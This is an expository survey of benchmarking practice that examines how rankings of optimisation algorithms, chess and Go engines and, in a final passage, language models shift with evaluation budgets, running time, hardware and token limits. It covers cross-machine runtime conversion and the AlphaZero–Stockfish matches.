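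| Evaluations | EA4eig | NL-SHADE-LBC | NL-SHADE-RSP | S-LSHADE-DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.08 | 2.21 | 2.79 | 2.92 |
| 200,000 | 2.50 | 2.58 | 2.25 | 2.67 |
| 400,000 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 2.75 | 2.92 |
| 800,000 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.25 |

Herzog and colleagues found no significant difference between the four methods at any budget, although each budget has a different winner and S-LSHADE-DP goes from last place at the first three budgets to first at the fourth. If the methods' order on each problem were random, their average ranks would have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.3. All 16 average ranks in the table are within 0.5 of 2.5, which is about what chance would produce.

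The results in 20 dimensions point the same way. One measure of how far a ranking has changed is Kendall's tau, which *Threshold-Based Selection for Continuous Optimization* (2026) uses to compare the rankings of nine methods at different budgets:

tau = (pairs of methods in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for a complete reversal. Compared with the ranking at 500,000 evaluations, tau is 0.33 at one million, 0.67 at two million and 1 at four million, so the order at the largest budget is the same as at the smallest. If the budget were causing the changes, one would expect the ranking to move further from the original as the budget grew, but it moved closer to it after one million.

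A lack of significance does not show that the methods are interchangeable, though. Twelve problems are few for such a test, and the averages are close partly because consistent differences on single problems cancel out. Leaving out S-LSHADE-DP, EA4eig had the smallest error on the fourth problem in 10 dimensions, followed by NL-SHADE-LBC and then NL-SHADE-RSP, at all four budgets. On the second problem, the three methods ranked in the opposite order at all four budgets. Someone whose problem resembled one of these two would have a clear choice among these three methods that did not depend on the budget.

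*Robust Differential Evolution via Nonlinear Population Size Reduction and Adaptive Restart* scored its seven methods out of 100 on the real-world problems of 2011, after 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000 evaluations. The order was identical at the first two budgets. At the third, a method called jSO rose from fourth place to second, but only 1.1 points separated second place from fourth. The bottom three methods were at least 30 points behind them and kept the same ranks at all three budgets.

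In this case, the small change in ranking followed a real trend. As the budget grew, jSO's score rose from 63 to 71 to 86, while the score of the method that started in second place rose from 68 to 83 to 85. These scores are evidence that jSO benefits more from a larger budget. The final order alone is weak evidence because the two methods finished only one point apart.

### Where the large reversals occur

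The rate of reversal depends on which methods and budgets a researcher includes, so these studies do not give a single figure. Herzog and colleagues compared four highly developed methods, three of them close relatives, over an eightfold range of budgets starting at 100,000 evaluations. Piotrowski's 2017 comparison covered very different kinds of methods over a hundredfold range starting at 5,000.

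Rankings can change within a fivefold increase in evaluations. *Loop-Extrusion Linkage* (2026) presents a method that quickly works out which variables in a solution depend on one another, and reports that the method beat jSO on all six test functions after 10,000 evaluations. By 50,000, its lead had shrunk or reversed on four of them. It had the best typical result of all the methods compared on three functions at the smaller budget and on none at the larger. The paper suggests using the method for the first phase of a search and then switching to a simpler one. Six functions are too few to show how common this pattern is, but a lead over the same rival that fades on most of them is harder to attribute to chance than a change of order among methods that perform almost equally.

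A method's early lead can come partly from how it chooses its first candidates. Oszczypała, Ibehej and Kůdela (2025), in *Large-scale benchmarking of multi-objective soft-computing metaheuristics for redundancy allocation*, compared 65 methods for deciding how many spare components to build into a system, aiming to keep it cheap and available for use. They ran every method with two ways of choosing its first candidates, one of them designed for this type of problem. The rankings depended strongly on the number of evaluations. With the specially designed start, NNIA and CMOPSO were competitive after few evaluations, and a version of the genetic algorithm NSGA-II did well with medium and large budgets.

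That start gave a substantial early advantage and could change which method was ahead, especially on larger problems. If only one method in a comparison gets it, that method may lead early because its first candidates are better, then fall behind once the other has had time to catch up. Such a reversal would have little to do with how the methods search.

Reversals also occur at budgets far below those of the competitions. *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* allowed 1,200 evaluations for a building design problem with 22 variables, some of them binary. In runs planned for that full budget, a hybrid particle swarm led for the first half, and differential evolution led for the second.

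For many engineers, only these small budgets matter. *REMBGO for Evaluation-Limited Optimization*, in which one of five methods went from first place to last, was written for a task where each evaluation simulates the power supply of an electric furnace. A single run of 1,040 evaluations took 98 to 273 minutes. At that speed, 500,000 evaluations would take one to three months, so a ranking at that budget does little to help engineers choose a method. The study therefore also ran its test problems at exactly 1,040 evaluations, with a separate experiment for each budget.

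## Should search methods be compared by evaluations or by time?

Most comparisons of optimisation methods count evaluations, because the count does not depend on the hardware. But users care about running time, and a method that needs few evaluations may take a long time to choose each one. Researchers on both sides want methods that finish quickly. They disagree about whether to measure running time directly or count a proxy for it.

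### The case for evaluations

In *Testing Heuristics*, Hooker (1995) criticised researchers for presenting new algorithms as winners of a race against older ones. He considered differences between machines the least serious problem with timed races, because researchers can use identical machines or adjust for speed. Differences in coding skill, tuning and effort are harder to remove. A new method may have to compete with a commercial program developed over decades, with clever use of the processor's memory.

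One of Hooker's examples is interior-point methods for linear programming, a type of planning problem with linear costs and limits. These methods appeared shortly before programs for the older simplex method became much faster. If they had appeared a couple of years later, they might have looked too unpromising to pursue.

Hooker instead proposes controlled experiments, which measure only what a theory predicts. Hooker's example is the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every formula in a set true. A common method sets one variable to true and then to false, simplifies the formulas each time, and repeats this with the next variable. This produces a tree of smaller problems, called nodes. To learn why some rules for picking the next variable work better than others, Hooker recommends counting nodes and then estimating the running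 time from the time per node.

Suppose that rule X produces 1,000 nodes at 5 milliseconds each, and rule Y produces 3,000 nodes at 1 millisecond each. X takes 5 seconds and Y takes 3. Total time shows only that Y is faster, while counting nodes as well shows that X would finish first if it processed each node twice as fast.

One objection is that tree size and time per node may be linked, because a rule can keep the tree small by doing more work at each node. Hooker replies that researchers should then model the combined effect and count the quantity the model predicts, such as the number of terms and formulas the program deletes. They can estimate the time from the average time per deletion.

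Hansen and colleagues cite Hooker to explain why the COCO benchmarking platform counts evaluations rather than processor time. Processor time depends on the programming language, the coding style and the machine, which they consider difficult or impractical to control. COCO includes only a short timing experiment, which gives a rough estimate of how much computation a method needs. They argue that if a method's own calculations take up most of the running time in some application, one can usually adjust the evaluation counts afterwards.

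Hooker's critique only partly supports counting evaluations, because it is aimed at competition between algorithms, and comparing them over 10,000 evaluations is still a competition. Counting evaluations removes the advantage of faster code but not that of better tuning. Vermetten's team found that it also leaves some differences between implementations of the same algorithm.

### The case for time

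*Time-Fair Benchmarking for Metaheuristics* (Lian, 2025) argues that many supposedly improved methods do better at equal evaluations only because the evaluation count leaves out their extra computation. A new method may, for instance, fit a statistical model in every iteration or need lengthy preparation before the search starts. *Performance Analysis of Selected Evolutionary Algorithms on Different Benchmark Functions* (Herzog, Brest and Bošković, 2022) likewise criticises the established measures for considering only solution quality at a preset stopping point, not speed.

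Lian proposes giving every method the same wall-clock time T on each problem, to be used in any way, including for restarts. If one run takes τ seconds, the method can complete T/τ runs, rounded down, and return the best result. Researchers would also have to report their hardware, software versions and tuning time.

Lian illustrates the proposal with an invented example, in which a standard particle swarm takes 10 seconds per run and an adaptive version takes 50. After 10,000 evaluations each, the adaptive version has the lower average error, 5.2 against 8.7. But the standard version can run five times in 50 seconds, and Lian supposes that the best of its five runs has an average error of 4.1.

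Restarts would not always help this much. If single-run results are normally distributed, the best of five averages 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean, so getting from 8.7 to 4.1 takes a standard deviation of about 4. With a standard deviation of 2, the best of five would average about 6.4, and the adaptive version would still do better.

The example also includes a target error of 5.0, which each version tries to reach within 50 seconds in 20 repetitions. The standard version succeeds in 19 of them, after 18 seconds on average, and the adaptive version succeeds in 17, after 22 seconds on average. In Lian's formula for the expected running time, each failure counts as the full 50 seconds:

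- standard version: (19 × 18 + 1 × 50)/19 = 20.6 seconds
- adaptive version: (17 × 22 + 3 × 50)/17 = 30.8 seconds.

Lian gives 20.5 and 25.9 seconds. The second figure comes from dividing 22 by the success rate of 0.85, which counts a failure as 22 seconds instead of 50. With the correct figures, the order is the same and the gap is wider. But because all the inputs are invented, the example supports the claim that the choice of unit can matter but isn't evidence of how often it does.

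Giving each method equal time brings back the problems Hooker described. A careful programmer could make the adaptive version several times faster without changing how it searches, and the ranking might reverse again. Lian's rules also allow a method to use several processor cores, which gives it more processor time than one that uses a single core. Reporting the number of cores makes this advantage visible but does not remove it.

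### Why generations are worse than either

A limit on generations fixes neither the number of evaluations nor the running time. In *Maximum number of generations as a stopping criterion considered harmful*, Ravber, Liu and colleagues (2022) compared seven evolutionary algorithms under several stopping rules, using 36 standard problems and one real-world problem. They rated the algorithms with a system borrowed from chess and found that the choice of stopping rule could produce statistically significant differences in the ranking.

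In one case, an algorithm used 50 times more evaluations in a single generation, which gave it a considerable advantage under a generation limit. Ravber and colleagues conclude that this calls most published work into question. One extreme case cannot show how many published rankings are wrong, but it shows that algorithms with the same generation limit can use very different numbers of evaluations.

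### Overhead in Bayesian optimisation

The clearest measurements of overhead come from Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to all the evaluations so far and uses it to choose each new candidate. The usual model, a Gaussian process, gives a predicted score for any unevaluated candidate and a measure of the prediction's uncertainty. The method then looks for the candidate with the best balance between a promising prediction and high uncertainty, which is itself an optimisation problem.

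Fitting the model involves inverting a matrix with one row for each past evaluation. With standard techniques, the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of rows, so ten times as many evaluations make the step a thousand times slower. An evolutionary algorithm takes about the same short time to generate each new candidate, however long it has been running.

In *Time Efficiency in Optimization with a Bayesian-Evolutionary Algorithm* (2020), Lan, Tomczak and colleagues ran Bayesian optimisation and an evolutionary algorithm for 1,500 evaluations on three test functions with 20 numbers per solution. They recorded each method's overhead and added an assumed 0.1, 1 or 10 seconds per evaluation. Bayesian optimisation reached better values overall, but after 190 to 300 evaluations it improved less per second than the evolutionary algorithm.

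At the switch, Bayesian optimisation was still closer to the best possible value, so further improvement was harder for it than for the evolutionary algorithm. Overhead seems to be only part of the explanation. Slowing evaluations by a factor of a hundred should make overhead matter much less, yet it delayed the switch by only about 10% to 40%. Bayesian optimisation had probably made most of its progress by then.

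The team also used both methods to find controllers for three simulated robots, each with three tasks, such as walking as fast as possible. According to the ratios they report, Bayesian optimisation produced final controllers that scored 12% to 44% higher than those from the evolutionary algorithm, but its runs took 3.4 to 11 times as long. The evolutionary algorithm stopped earlier because it finished its evaluations sooner, so these runs don't show whether it would have caught up if it had run for as long as Bayesian optimisation.

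A hybrid that began with Bayesian optimisation and switched to an evolutionary algorithm after 300 evaluations did better than either method alone. Its controllers scored 11.5% to 35.6% higher than those from Bayesian optimisation, and it took between a ninth and a third of the time. Lan and colleagues also changed how the evolutionary part makes new candidates, so the switch may not account for all of the gain. Even so, the later part of the Bayesian runs was a poor use of time on these tasks.

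Wycoff (2026), in *Acquisition for Spherical-Linear Bayesian Optimization on the Cube*, ran the faster methods for longer, which allows a comparison at equal time. The paper presents a fast form of Bayesian optimisation that maps the candidates onto a sphere and replaces the Gaussian process with a linear model. It chooses the next candidate with a procedure that never needed more than eight steps in the experiments. The fastest variant also keeps some of the model's settings fixed instead of refitting them during the search.

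On a vehicle design problem with 124 variables, standard Bayesian optimisation had a median result of 215 after 1,000 evaluations, compared with 242 for the quickest variant (lower is better). However, the quickest variant did better when both methods were given little running time. When tuning 388 settings of a machine-learning model, the standard method again did better after 1,000 evaluations, with 0.050 against 0.061. But when the methods were compared at equal running times, the quickest variant was ahead at every time where Wycoff had results for it.

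These two problems were among the five that Wycoff used while developing the method, so they may have favoured it. But the pattern also appears on Hopper, a robot control problem that Wycoff added later. There, the standard method was far ahead of the linear ones after 1,000 evaluations, and the quickest variant led at short running times. The times come from a shared computer cluster, where other users' programs can interfere, so small differences mean little.

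Bayesian optimisation does not always have high overhead. *Bayesian Optimization of Combinatorial Structures* (2018) measured how long two Bayesian methods took to reach a set target on a problem with 24 yes-or-no variables, averaged over 100 runs. A method that chose candidates by expected improvement, a common rule, took about 413 seconds, while the fastest version of the paper's new method took 62. The paper attributes the slower result to the time needed to find the best candidate under expected improvement. The totals alone do not show how much of the difference came from that search and how much from the new method needing fewer evaluations.

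### Accuracy and speed in tree search

A similar choice arises with chess and Go programs that explore a tree of possible moves and use a neural network to assess the positions they reach. A larger network usually assesses positions more accurately but takes longer, so the program can examine fewer of them in the same time. This extra time is part of the evaluation itself, but a count of positions leaves it out, just as it leaves out overhead.

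Lan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search*, studied this trade-off in NoGo, a variant of Go that forbids captures. They note that programs with larger networks tend to be stronger when all examine the same number of positions. Their large network needs about eight times as much computation per position as their small one, so for a fair comparison they let the small network examine eight times as many positions.

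The large network still did better. Its highest rating was 472 Elo points above an established NoGo program, compared with 323 for the small network. (On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of games, if there are no draws.) The networks' average ratings were much closer, at 309 and 277, which suggests that the large network gained most of its advantage at larger budgets.

The best result, 527 points, came from splitting the computation equally between the two networks. The small network explored many lines of play, and the large one evaluated the positions the small one had visited most. Replacing the small network with an even weaker one made little difference, as long as it examined the same number of positions. The small network therefore seems to help mainly by searching further ahead, rather than by evaluating positions accurately.

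The team estimated the computation needed for each position from the size of the network and ignored the time for the rest of the search. Their result therefore applies to equal estimated computation, which may differ from equal running time.

*Rapfi* (2025) presents a network for Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row. The network may judge single positions less accurately than larger, conventional networks, but it runs orders of magnitude faster. In matches of 400 games with equal time per move, its speed outweighed any loss of accuracy, and it was stronger than the larger networks. Its lead narrowed slightly when both sides had more time, as one would expect if accuracy matters more in longer searches.

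Under a very short time limit, tree search can work better without a neural network. *Single-Agent Optimization Through Policy Iteration Using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) compared a plain tree search with two network-guided versions on a single-player task. With one second of search, the plain version scored higher in every configuration. The paper suggests that when time is short, many weak simulations, which build a deeper tree, may be more useful than a few well-informed ones.

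But the slower network can still win. In *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020), a large Mobile network played best in a tournament with one second per move, although residual networks, a common type, processed small batches of positions more than twice as fast as Mobile networks. With large batches, the speeds were close. Because the relative speed of two networks depends on batch size as well as design, a comparison made with one batch size may not apply to another.

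An advantage at equal time can also stay about the same when both sides get more time. *Chessformer* (2026) tested a new chess network against an older design in two matches of 2,000 games, with twice as much time in the second match. The new network led by 112 Elo points in the first and 111 in the second. Within that range, someone choosing between these two networks would not need to know exactly how much time the program will have.

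### How large is the overhead in the intended use?

Lian accepts that evaluation budgets may remain appropriate when evaluations take up most of the time, as in slow simulations, and Hansen and colleagues accept that their counts need adjusting when a method's own calculations do. Which unit to use therefore depends on how long those calculations take compared with an evaluation in the intended use. For methods A and B, the choice of unit made almost no difference once an evaluation took a second.

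The time an evaluation takes can be very different in the test and in the intended use. Standard test functions are formulas that a computer can calculate almost instantly, but researchers often use them in place of simulations that take minutes. Timing methods on the formulas would make Bayesian optimisation look far too slow for such simulations. Counting evaluations would make it look too good for real problems that are as quick to evaluate as the formulas.

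The ratio can also change during a run. Suppose choosing a candidate takes 1 millisecond after 100 evaluations and this time grows with the cube of the number of past evaluations.

| Past evaluations | Overhead for the next candidate | Overhead as a share of its total time, if an evaluation takes 1 second | The same share, if an evaluation takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 ms | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
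| 1,000 | 1 s | 50% | 0.2% |
| 5,000 | 125 s | 99% | 17% |

Counting evaluations is reasonable for a search of 100 one-second evaluations but misleading for a search of 1,000. If each evaluation takes ten minutes, counting is reasonable for both search sizes, and a search of 5,000 would take more than a month anyway.

A researcher who does not know the intended use can record the overhead separately and calculate the running time for any evaluation cost:

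time after n evaluations = n × assumed time per evaluation + total overhead so far.

Lan and colleagues and Wycoff both did this. With evaluations in batches of 50, Wycoff's quickest variant performed best when an evaluation took less than 1 second, and a slower variant that refits the model's settings performed best when it took more than 10 seconds. Users can therefore reach different choices from the same recorded runs, depending on how long their evaluations take.

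The calculation requires the time per evaluation to be roughly the same for every candidate and every method, which is not true of the game programs. It also requires the faster method to run past the shared evaluation limit. Otherwise its curve will end before the slower method's, as happened with the evolutionary algorithm on the robot tasks.

Evaluating candidates in parallel can increase the share of running time spent on overhead. Suppose an evaluation takes 100 seconds and choosing each candidate takes 1 second. If a laboratory evaluates one candidate at a time, overhead is about 1% of the running time. If it can evaluate 50 at once but still has to choose them one after another, each batch takes 50 seconds to choose and 100 seconds to evaluate, so overhead rises to a third. A laboratory that buys more machines may therefore need to compare search methods by time, even though each evaluation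 takes as long as before.

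## How can results from different machines be compared?

Comparing two search methods by running time is simple when both run on the same computer, but this is often impossible. For example, a researcher may want to compare a new method with one from an old paper that gives results and running times but no code. Allowing both methods the same number of seconds is unfair if one computer is faster. Counting evaluations instead removes the effect of computer speed, but it leaves out overhead, and the paper may not give the count.

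Arza, Ceberio and colleagues (2023), in *On the Fair Comparison of Optimization Algorithms in Different Machines*, measured how easily unequal time leads to false conclusions. They compared two identical copies of a random search on 16 problems, gave one copy extra time, and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. A statistical test at the usual 5% level should wrongly find that copy better about 5% of the time. When it had 32% more time, the error rate more than doubled.

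### Equivalent runtime

A run of a search method is a fixed sequence of instructions once the problem, the random numbers and the stopping point are set. A second computer could run the same sequence and reach the same solution, but it would take a different amount of time. Arza and colleagues call the second computer's time the equivalent runtime, and the new method should be given that much time on the second computer.

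A researcher without the published method's code cannot measure how long the method would take on their own machine, so Arza and colleagues estimate that runtime. They assume that the runtimes of any two programs keep roughly the same ratio on every machine. If a reference program takes 40 seconds on the original machine and 20 on the researcher's, then every other program should also take about half as long on the researcher's machine.

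To check whether runtimes on two machines differ by a constant ratio, Arza and colleagues ran four simple search methods on 16 problems, for 2 million evaluations each, on eight computers. The correlation between two computers' runtimes on these 64 runs averaged 0.99 across all pairs. The runtimes therefore lie close to a straight line, but a constant ratio also requires the line to pass through zero. They assume that it does, because a program that takes no time on one machine should take none on another.

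Their reference program consists of all 64 runs, one after another. A researcher doesn't have to run it, because its runtime can be predicted from the processor's PassMark single-thread score, a public rating of how fast a processor runs a program on one core. The eight processors scored between 539 and 2185, and the runtime fell roughly in a straight line as the score rose:

reference runtime ≈ 2008 − 0.6228 × score.

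Let t1 be the published runtime, s1 the score of the original processor and s2 the score of the researcher's. Dividing the reference runtime on the researcher's machine by the one on the original machine, and multiplying by t1, gives the estimate

t2 = t1 × (3223.49 − s2)/(3223.49 − s1).

If the published method ran for 100 seconds on a processor with a score of 1,000, and the researcher's processor has a score of 2,000, then

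t2 = 100 × 1223.49/2223.49 = 55 seconds.

### Why the estimate is deliberately short

The researcher usually wants to show that the new method is better. If the new method gets too much time, it may win for that reason alone. Giving it too little time can only make its results worse, so the researcher may miss a real improvement. Arza and colleagues consider this the lesser error, because further experiments can still find the improvement.

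They therefore multiply the estimate by a safety factor of at most 1. With a factor of 0.5, the new method in the example gets 27.5 seconds instead of 55.

To measure how much protection each factor gives, they left out two of the machines and one of the 64 runs, fitted the line to the remaining data, and predicted the missing runtime. They did this for every combination and counted how often the prediction was too long. Their worked examples imply a factor of about 0.81 for a 10% risk of giving too much time and about 0.59 for a 1% risk. In the example, these factors give 45 and 32 seconds. These risks are rough estimates because all the predictions come from eight machines.

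### The modified sign test

Arza and colleagues then compare the two methods with a sign test, which counts how many problems each method wins and ignores ties and the size of the differences. Suppose the new method loses on 3 of 20 problems. If the methods were equally good, the chance of 3 or fewer losses would be 0.13%.

But the new method may have had too much time on some of the problems. The modified test assumes the worst, which is that the extra time turned a loss into a win wherever this happened. For three observed losses to hide five real ones, the new method must have had too much time on at least two problems. With n problems, k observed losses and a risk q of too much time on each problem, the upper limit on the p-value is

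p = sum over v from 0 to n of P(v heads in n fair coin tosses) × P(too much time on at least v − k of n problems).

The second probability is 1 when v is no larger than k. For 3 losses in 20 and a risk of 10%, the limit is 4.4%, compared with 0.13% in the ordinary test. Lowering the risk reduces the correction needed but also gives the new method less time.

The formula assumes that timing errors on different problems are independent. Arza and colleagues concede that this is questionable, because every comparison uses the same two machines. In the extreme case, the new method would get too much time on every problem or on none. With a 10% risk of too much time, the chance of a false claim could reach 10% however few problems the new method lost, so no result could be significant at the 5% level. With a 1% risk, the dependence would add at most one percentage point to the ordinary p-value.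 Arza and colleagues use the smaller risk, which is much safer, in their own applications.

### Two applications

Both applications use the quadratic assignment problem, the problem of placing facilities, such as hospital departments, so that those with the most traffic between them are close together. The new method is a simple local search that restarts from a random arrangement when it gets stuck. It ran on a slow processor whose score was 1012.

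The first comparison was with a published memetic algorithm, which combines an evolutionary algorithm with local search and was run on a processor with a score of 1219. For one problem with a published runtime of 486 seconds, the formula gives the local search 536 seconds without the safety factor and 314 seconds with it. The memetic algorithm found the better solution on all 16 problems listed (the calculation in the paper uses 15), so there was no evidence that the local search was better. This doesn't prove that the memetic algorithm was better, because the local search had only about 59% of its estimated fair time.

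Arza and colleagues say that using the original runtimes would have favoured the local search. However, 486 seconds would have been about 9% too short by their own formula without the safety factor.

The second comparison was with a method that builds a statistical model of good solutions and draws new candidates from it. This method had run on a much faster processor, with a score of 2182, so a published runtime of 50 seconds was converted to 106 seconds without the safety factor and 62 with it. The local search won on 13 problems, lost on 4 and tied on 5. It was significantly better despite its short runtime, with a p-value of 3.3% on the modified test and 2.5% on the ordinary one.

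All four of the local search's losses were among the six problems with 40 or more facilities, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the smaller problems. With its full equivalent runtime, it might have done better on the large ones too.

### Where the conversion fails

The formula gives a runtime of zero for a processor with a score of 3223.49 and a negative runtime for anything faster. It becomes unreliable well below that score. It converts a runtime of 100 seconds on a processor scoring 2,000 to 18 seconds on one scoring 3,000, although the second score is only 50% higher. If speed were proportional to the score, the result would be 67 seconds.

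That error works against the new method, but a move in the opposite direction is more dangerous. For a move from a score of 3,000 to 2,000, the formula gives 547 seconds, compared with 150 if speed were proportional to the score. Even with a safety factor of 0.59, the formula would give more than twice the proportional estimate. Arza and colleagues recommend the formula only for scores between 411 and 2185, which covered more than 70% of the processors on their list in 2023, so it needs to be refitted for faster processors.

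Within that range, the estimates also worked for programs unlike the ones used to fit the line. Arza and colleagues tested four such programs, including one that finds the first million prime numbers, on five other processors. The errors were about as large as in the original data.

All these programs ran on a single processor core. The conversion is harder for programs that use several cores, because a method that can use only four gains nothing from a machine with sixteen. Some programs also depend more on memory speed than on processor speed.

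The assumption of a constant ratio is least plausible when only one of the programs suits a graphics processor (GPU). A GPU carries out many similar calculations at once, which helps neural networks but is of little use to a program that follows branching rules. Suppose a program of each kind takes 100 seconds on an ordinary processor. If adding a GPU cuts the neural network's time to 2 seconds and leaves the other program's time unchanged, the ratio of their runtimes changes from 1 to 1/50, so a single score for each machine cannot describe its speed on both programs.

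### AlphaZero against Stockfish

Two chess matches between Stockfish and AlphaZero, in 2017 and 2018, made this problem famous. Stockfish, then a leading chess program, examined as many positions as possible and judged them with rules that people had written and tuned. AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It used a large neural network to choose which positions to examine and to judge them, and ran on tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks.

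*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported the first match. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018) reported the second.

| | First match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
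| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 processor threads, 1 GB for stored positions | 44 processor cores, 32 GB for stored positions |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| Positions per second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Positions per second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |

Letting Stockfish and AlphaZero search the same number of positions per move would not have made their matches fairer, because Stockfish would have had about a thousandth of AlphaZero's thinking time.

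Critics of the first match objected to both the hardware and the settings. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) argued that the programs did not compete on equal terms, citing the 5,000 TPUs that generated AlphaZero's training games. AlphaZero played the match itself on four TPUs. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura told Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, that Stockfish was in effect running on a laptop and would need a supercomputer for a fair match.

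Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, complained that the version of Stockfish used was a year old, had too little memory for its number of threads, and could not spend longer on critical moves because every move had the same time limit. He expected many more draws under normal conditions, but also called the comparison "apples to orangutans" because the programs used such different techniques and hardware.

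The second match addressed most of the complaints about settings. Stockfish had more memory and could manage its own time, and AlphaZero also won extra matches against a newer version and against one with a library of strong opening moves. In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the results, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) responded to the complaints about hardware by saying that each program had run on the type of machine it was designed for. Stockfish could not use TPUs. They also said that each of AlphaZero's four TPUs was similar in speed to a Titan V, a GPU anyone could buy. ChessBase noted that a $1,200 graphics card performed almost as well as a Titan V, so four of them would have cost about $4,800, far less than a supercomputer.

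AlphaZero's share of the points, counting each draw as half a point, fell from 64% to 57% under the new conditions, reducing its lead from about 100 Elo points to 52. Draws rose from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had predicted. The new conditions may have contributed to these changes, but AlphaZero had also changed between the matches, so the scores do not show how much of the difference came from Stockfish's better settings.

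### How unequal could the hardware have been?

Silver and colleagues also played matches in which they reduced AlphaZero's thinking time but not Stockfish's. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, when it examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports that Stockfish outscored AlphaZero once it had 30 times as much time.

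These matches let readers compare the programs without knowing exactly how many processor cores equal four TPUs. Giving AlphaZero a tenth of the time has roughly the same effect as running it on a machine ten times slower. A reader who thinks the TPUs gave AlphaZero a fivefold advantage should still conclude that it was the stronger program, while one who puts the advantage at thirtyfold or more should conclude that its opponent was.

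The ranking also depended on thinking time. According to *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019), AlphaZero searched more effectively than Stockfish in the 2017 tests only after about 30,000 positions. At AlphaZero's speed, that took less than half a second.

The same paper describes how a program of this type performed without a GPU or TPU. Its neural-network program, CrazyAra, plays crazyhouse, a form of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board. On an ordinary processor, CrazyAra examined 330 positions per second, while its conventional rivals examined between 1 million and 4.6 million, or 3,000 to 14,000 times as many. The corresponding factor between Stockfish and AlphaZero was 1,000. CrazyAra lost every game to Stockfish on this hardware. The games and networks differ, so the figures do not predict how AlphaZero would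 have done on an ordinary processor, but they show how much a choice of "equal" hardware can favour one type of program.

### Tournaments with two kinds of machine

Chess tournament organisers have to choose hardware for both conventional programs and those that use GPUs. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) provides a separate machine for each type. The GPU machine runs programs such as Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project built on AlphaZero's principles.

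Some researchers use the championship as a standard for their own comparisons. *Chess AI* (2021) took the speeds from a TCEC final, where Stockfish examined about 1,084 times as many positions per second as Leela, and treated this ratio as fair. In the paper's own test, on a famous chess puzzle, Stockfish examined 1.9 billion positions and Leela 60 million, a ratio of only about 32. By the TCEC standard, Leela had 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish (1,084/32), yet it failed to find the solution. This estimate is valid only if the TCEC organisers' choice of hardware was fair.

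Upgrades to different kinds of machine are hard to compare. Chessdom's *Innovations in Top Chess Engine Championship Season 28* (2025) describes upgrades to the competition's CPU and GPU machines. The CPU machine received processors with an estimated total PassMark score four and a half to five times as high as before. The GPU machine went from two GPUs to eight of a newer type, with about six times as many units specialised for neural-network calculations. These increases use different measures, so they do not show which machine gained more.

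In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, a computer chess forum discussion from February 2026, Schröder asked whether it was fair to give Stockfish 512 processor threads and Leela eight GPUs. One participant answered that the GPUs had 174,080 cores, and Schröder objected that GPU cores and conventional processor cores are not comparable. Jonathan Rosenthal instead compared electrical power, 4,600 watts for the GPUs and 720 for the conventional processors, and concluded that the hardware did not favour Stockfish by any measure he could think of.

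More hardware also helps some programs more than others. Uski, in *Lzero is number 5. engine?*, another forum discussion, estimated that going from 128 to 256 processor cores adds only one or two Elo points. If that is right, doubling the hardware on both sides would favour whichever program still had more to gain from it. The upgrade seems to have changed little. According to the results in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, Leela scored 41.5 points out of 100 against Stockfish in the last final before the upgrade and 42.5 in the first one after it, though both programs had also changed between the two.

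Chess.com's computer championship has instead kept the same two machines for years. Andrew Grant, another participant in Schröder's discussion, argued that changes in its rankings therefore reflect better software rather than better hardware. In that championship, Leela has fallen from contending for first place to about fifth in games with ten minutes per player plus three seconds per move, and lower in faster games. The fixed machines let observers follow each program's progress, but Leela's exact rank still depends on which GPUs the organisers originally chose.

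## Does the best language model depend on the token budget?

The best language model sometimes depends on the token budget. Rankings reverse most clearly when the budget is too small for one model to finish its answers. With larger budgets, a model's lead often grows or shrinks without changing the order, although some current leading models swap places between their lowest and highest settings.

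A token limit stops a model even if it is partway through its answer. Testers can also use a reasoning-effort setting, such as "low" or "high", which controls roughly how long a model reasons before it answers but does not fix the exact number of tokens.

### Four open models with short token limits

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four models that anyone can download: Meta's LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.3 70B, Alibaba's Qwen-3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. They set seven token limits, doubling from 64 to 4,096, and counted an answer as wrong if it reached the limit before giving a result. The three benchmarks were GSM8K (1,319 grade-school mathematics problems), MATH-500 (500 competition mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond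 (198 graduate-level science questions).

| Benchmark | Token limit | Leader | Second | Significance of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.6% | p < 0.001 |
| GSM8K | 512 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 76.6% | not significant |
| GSM8K | 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | Qwen-3 32B, 80.2% | p < 0.001 |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | Qwen-3 32B, 91.7% | p < 0.001 |
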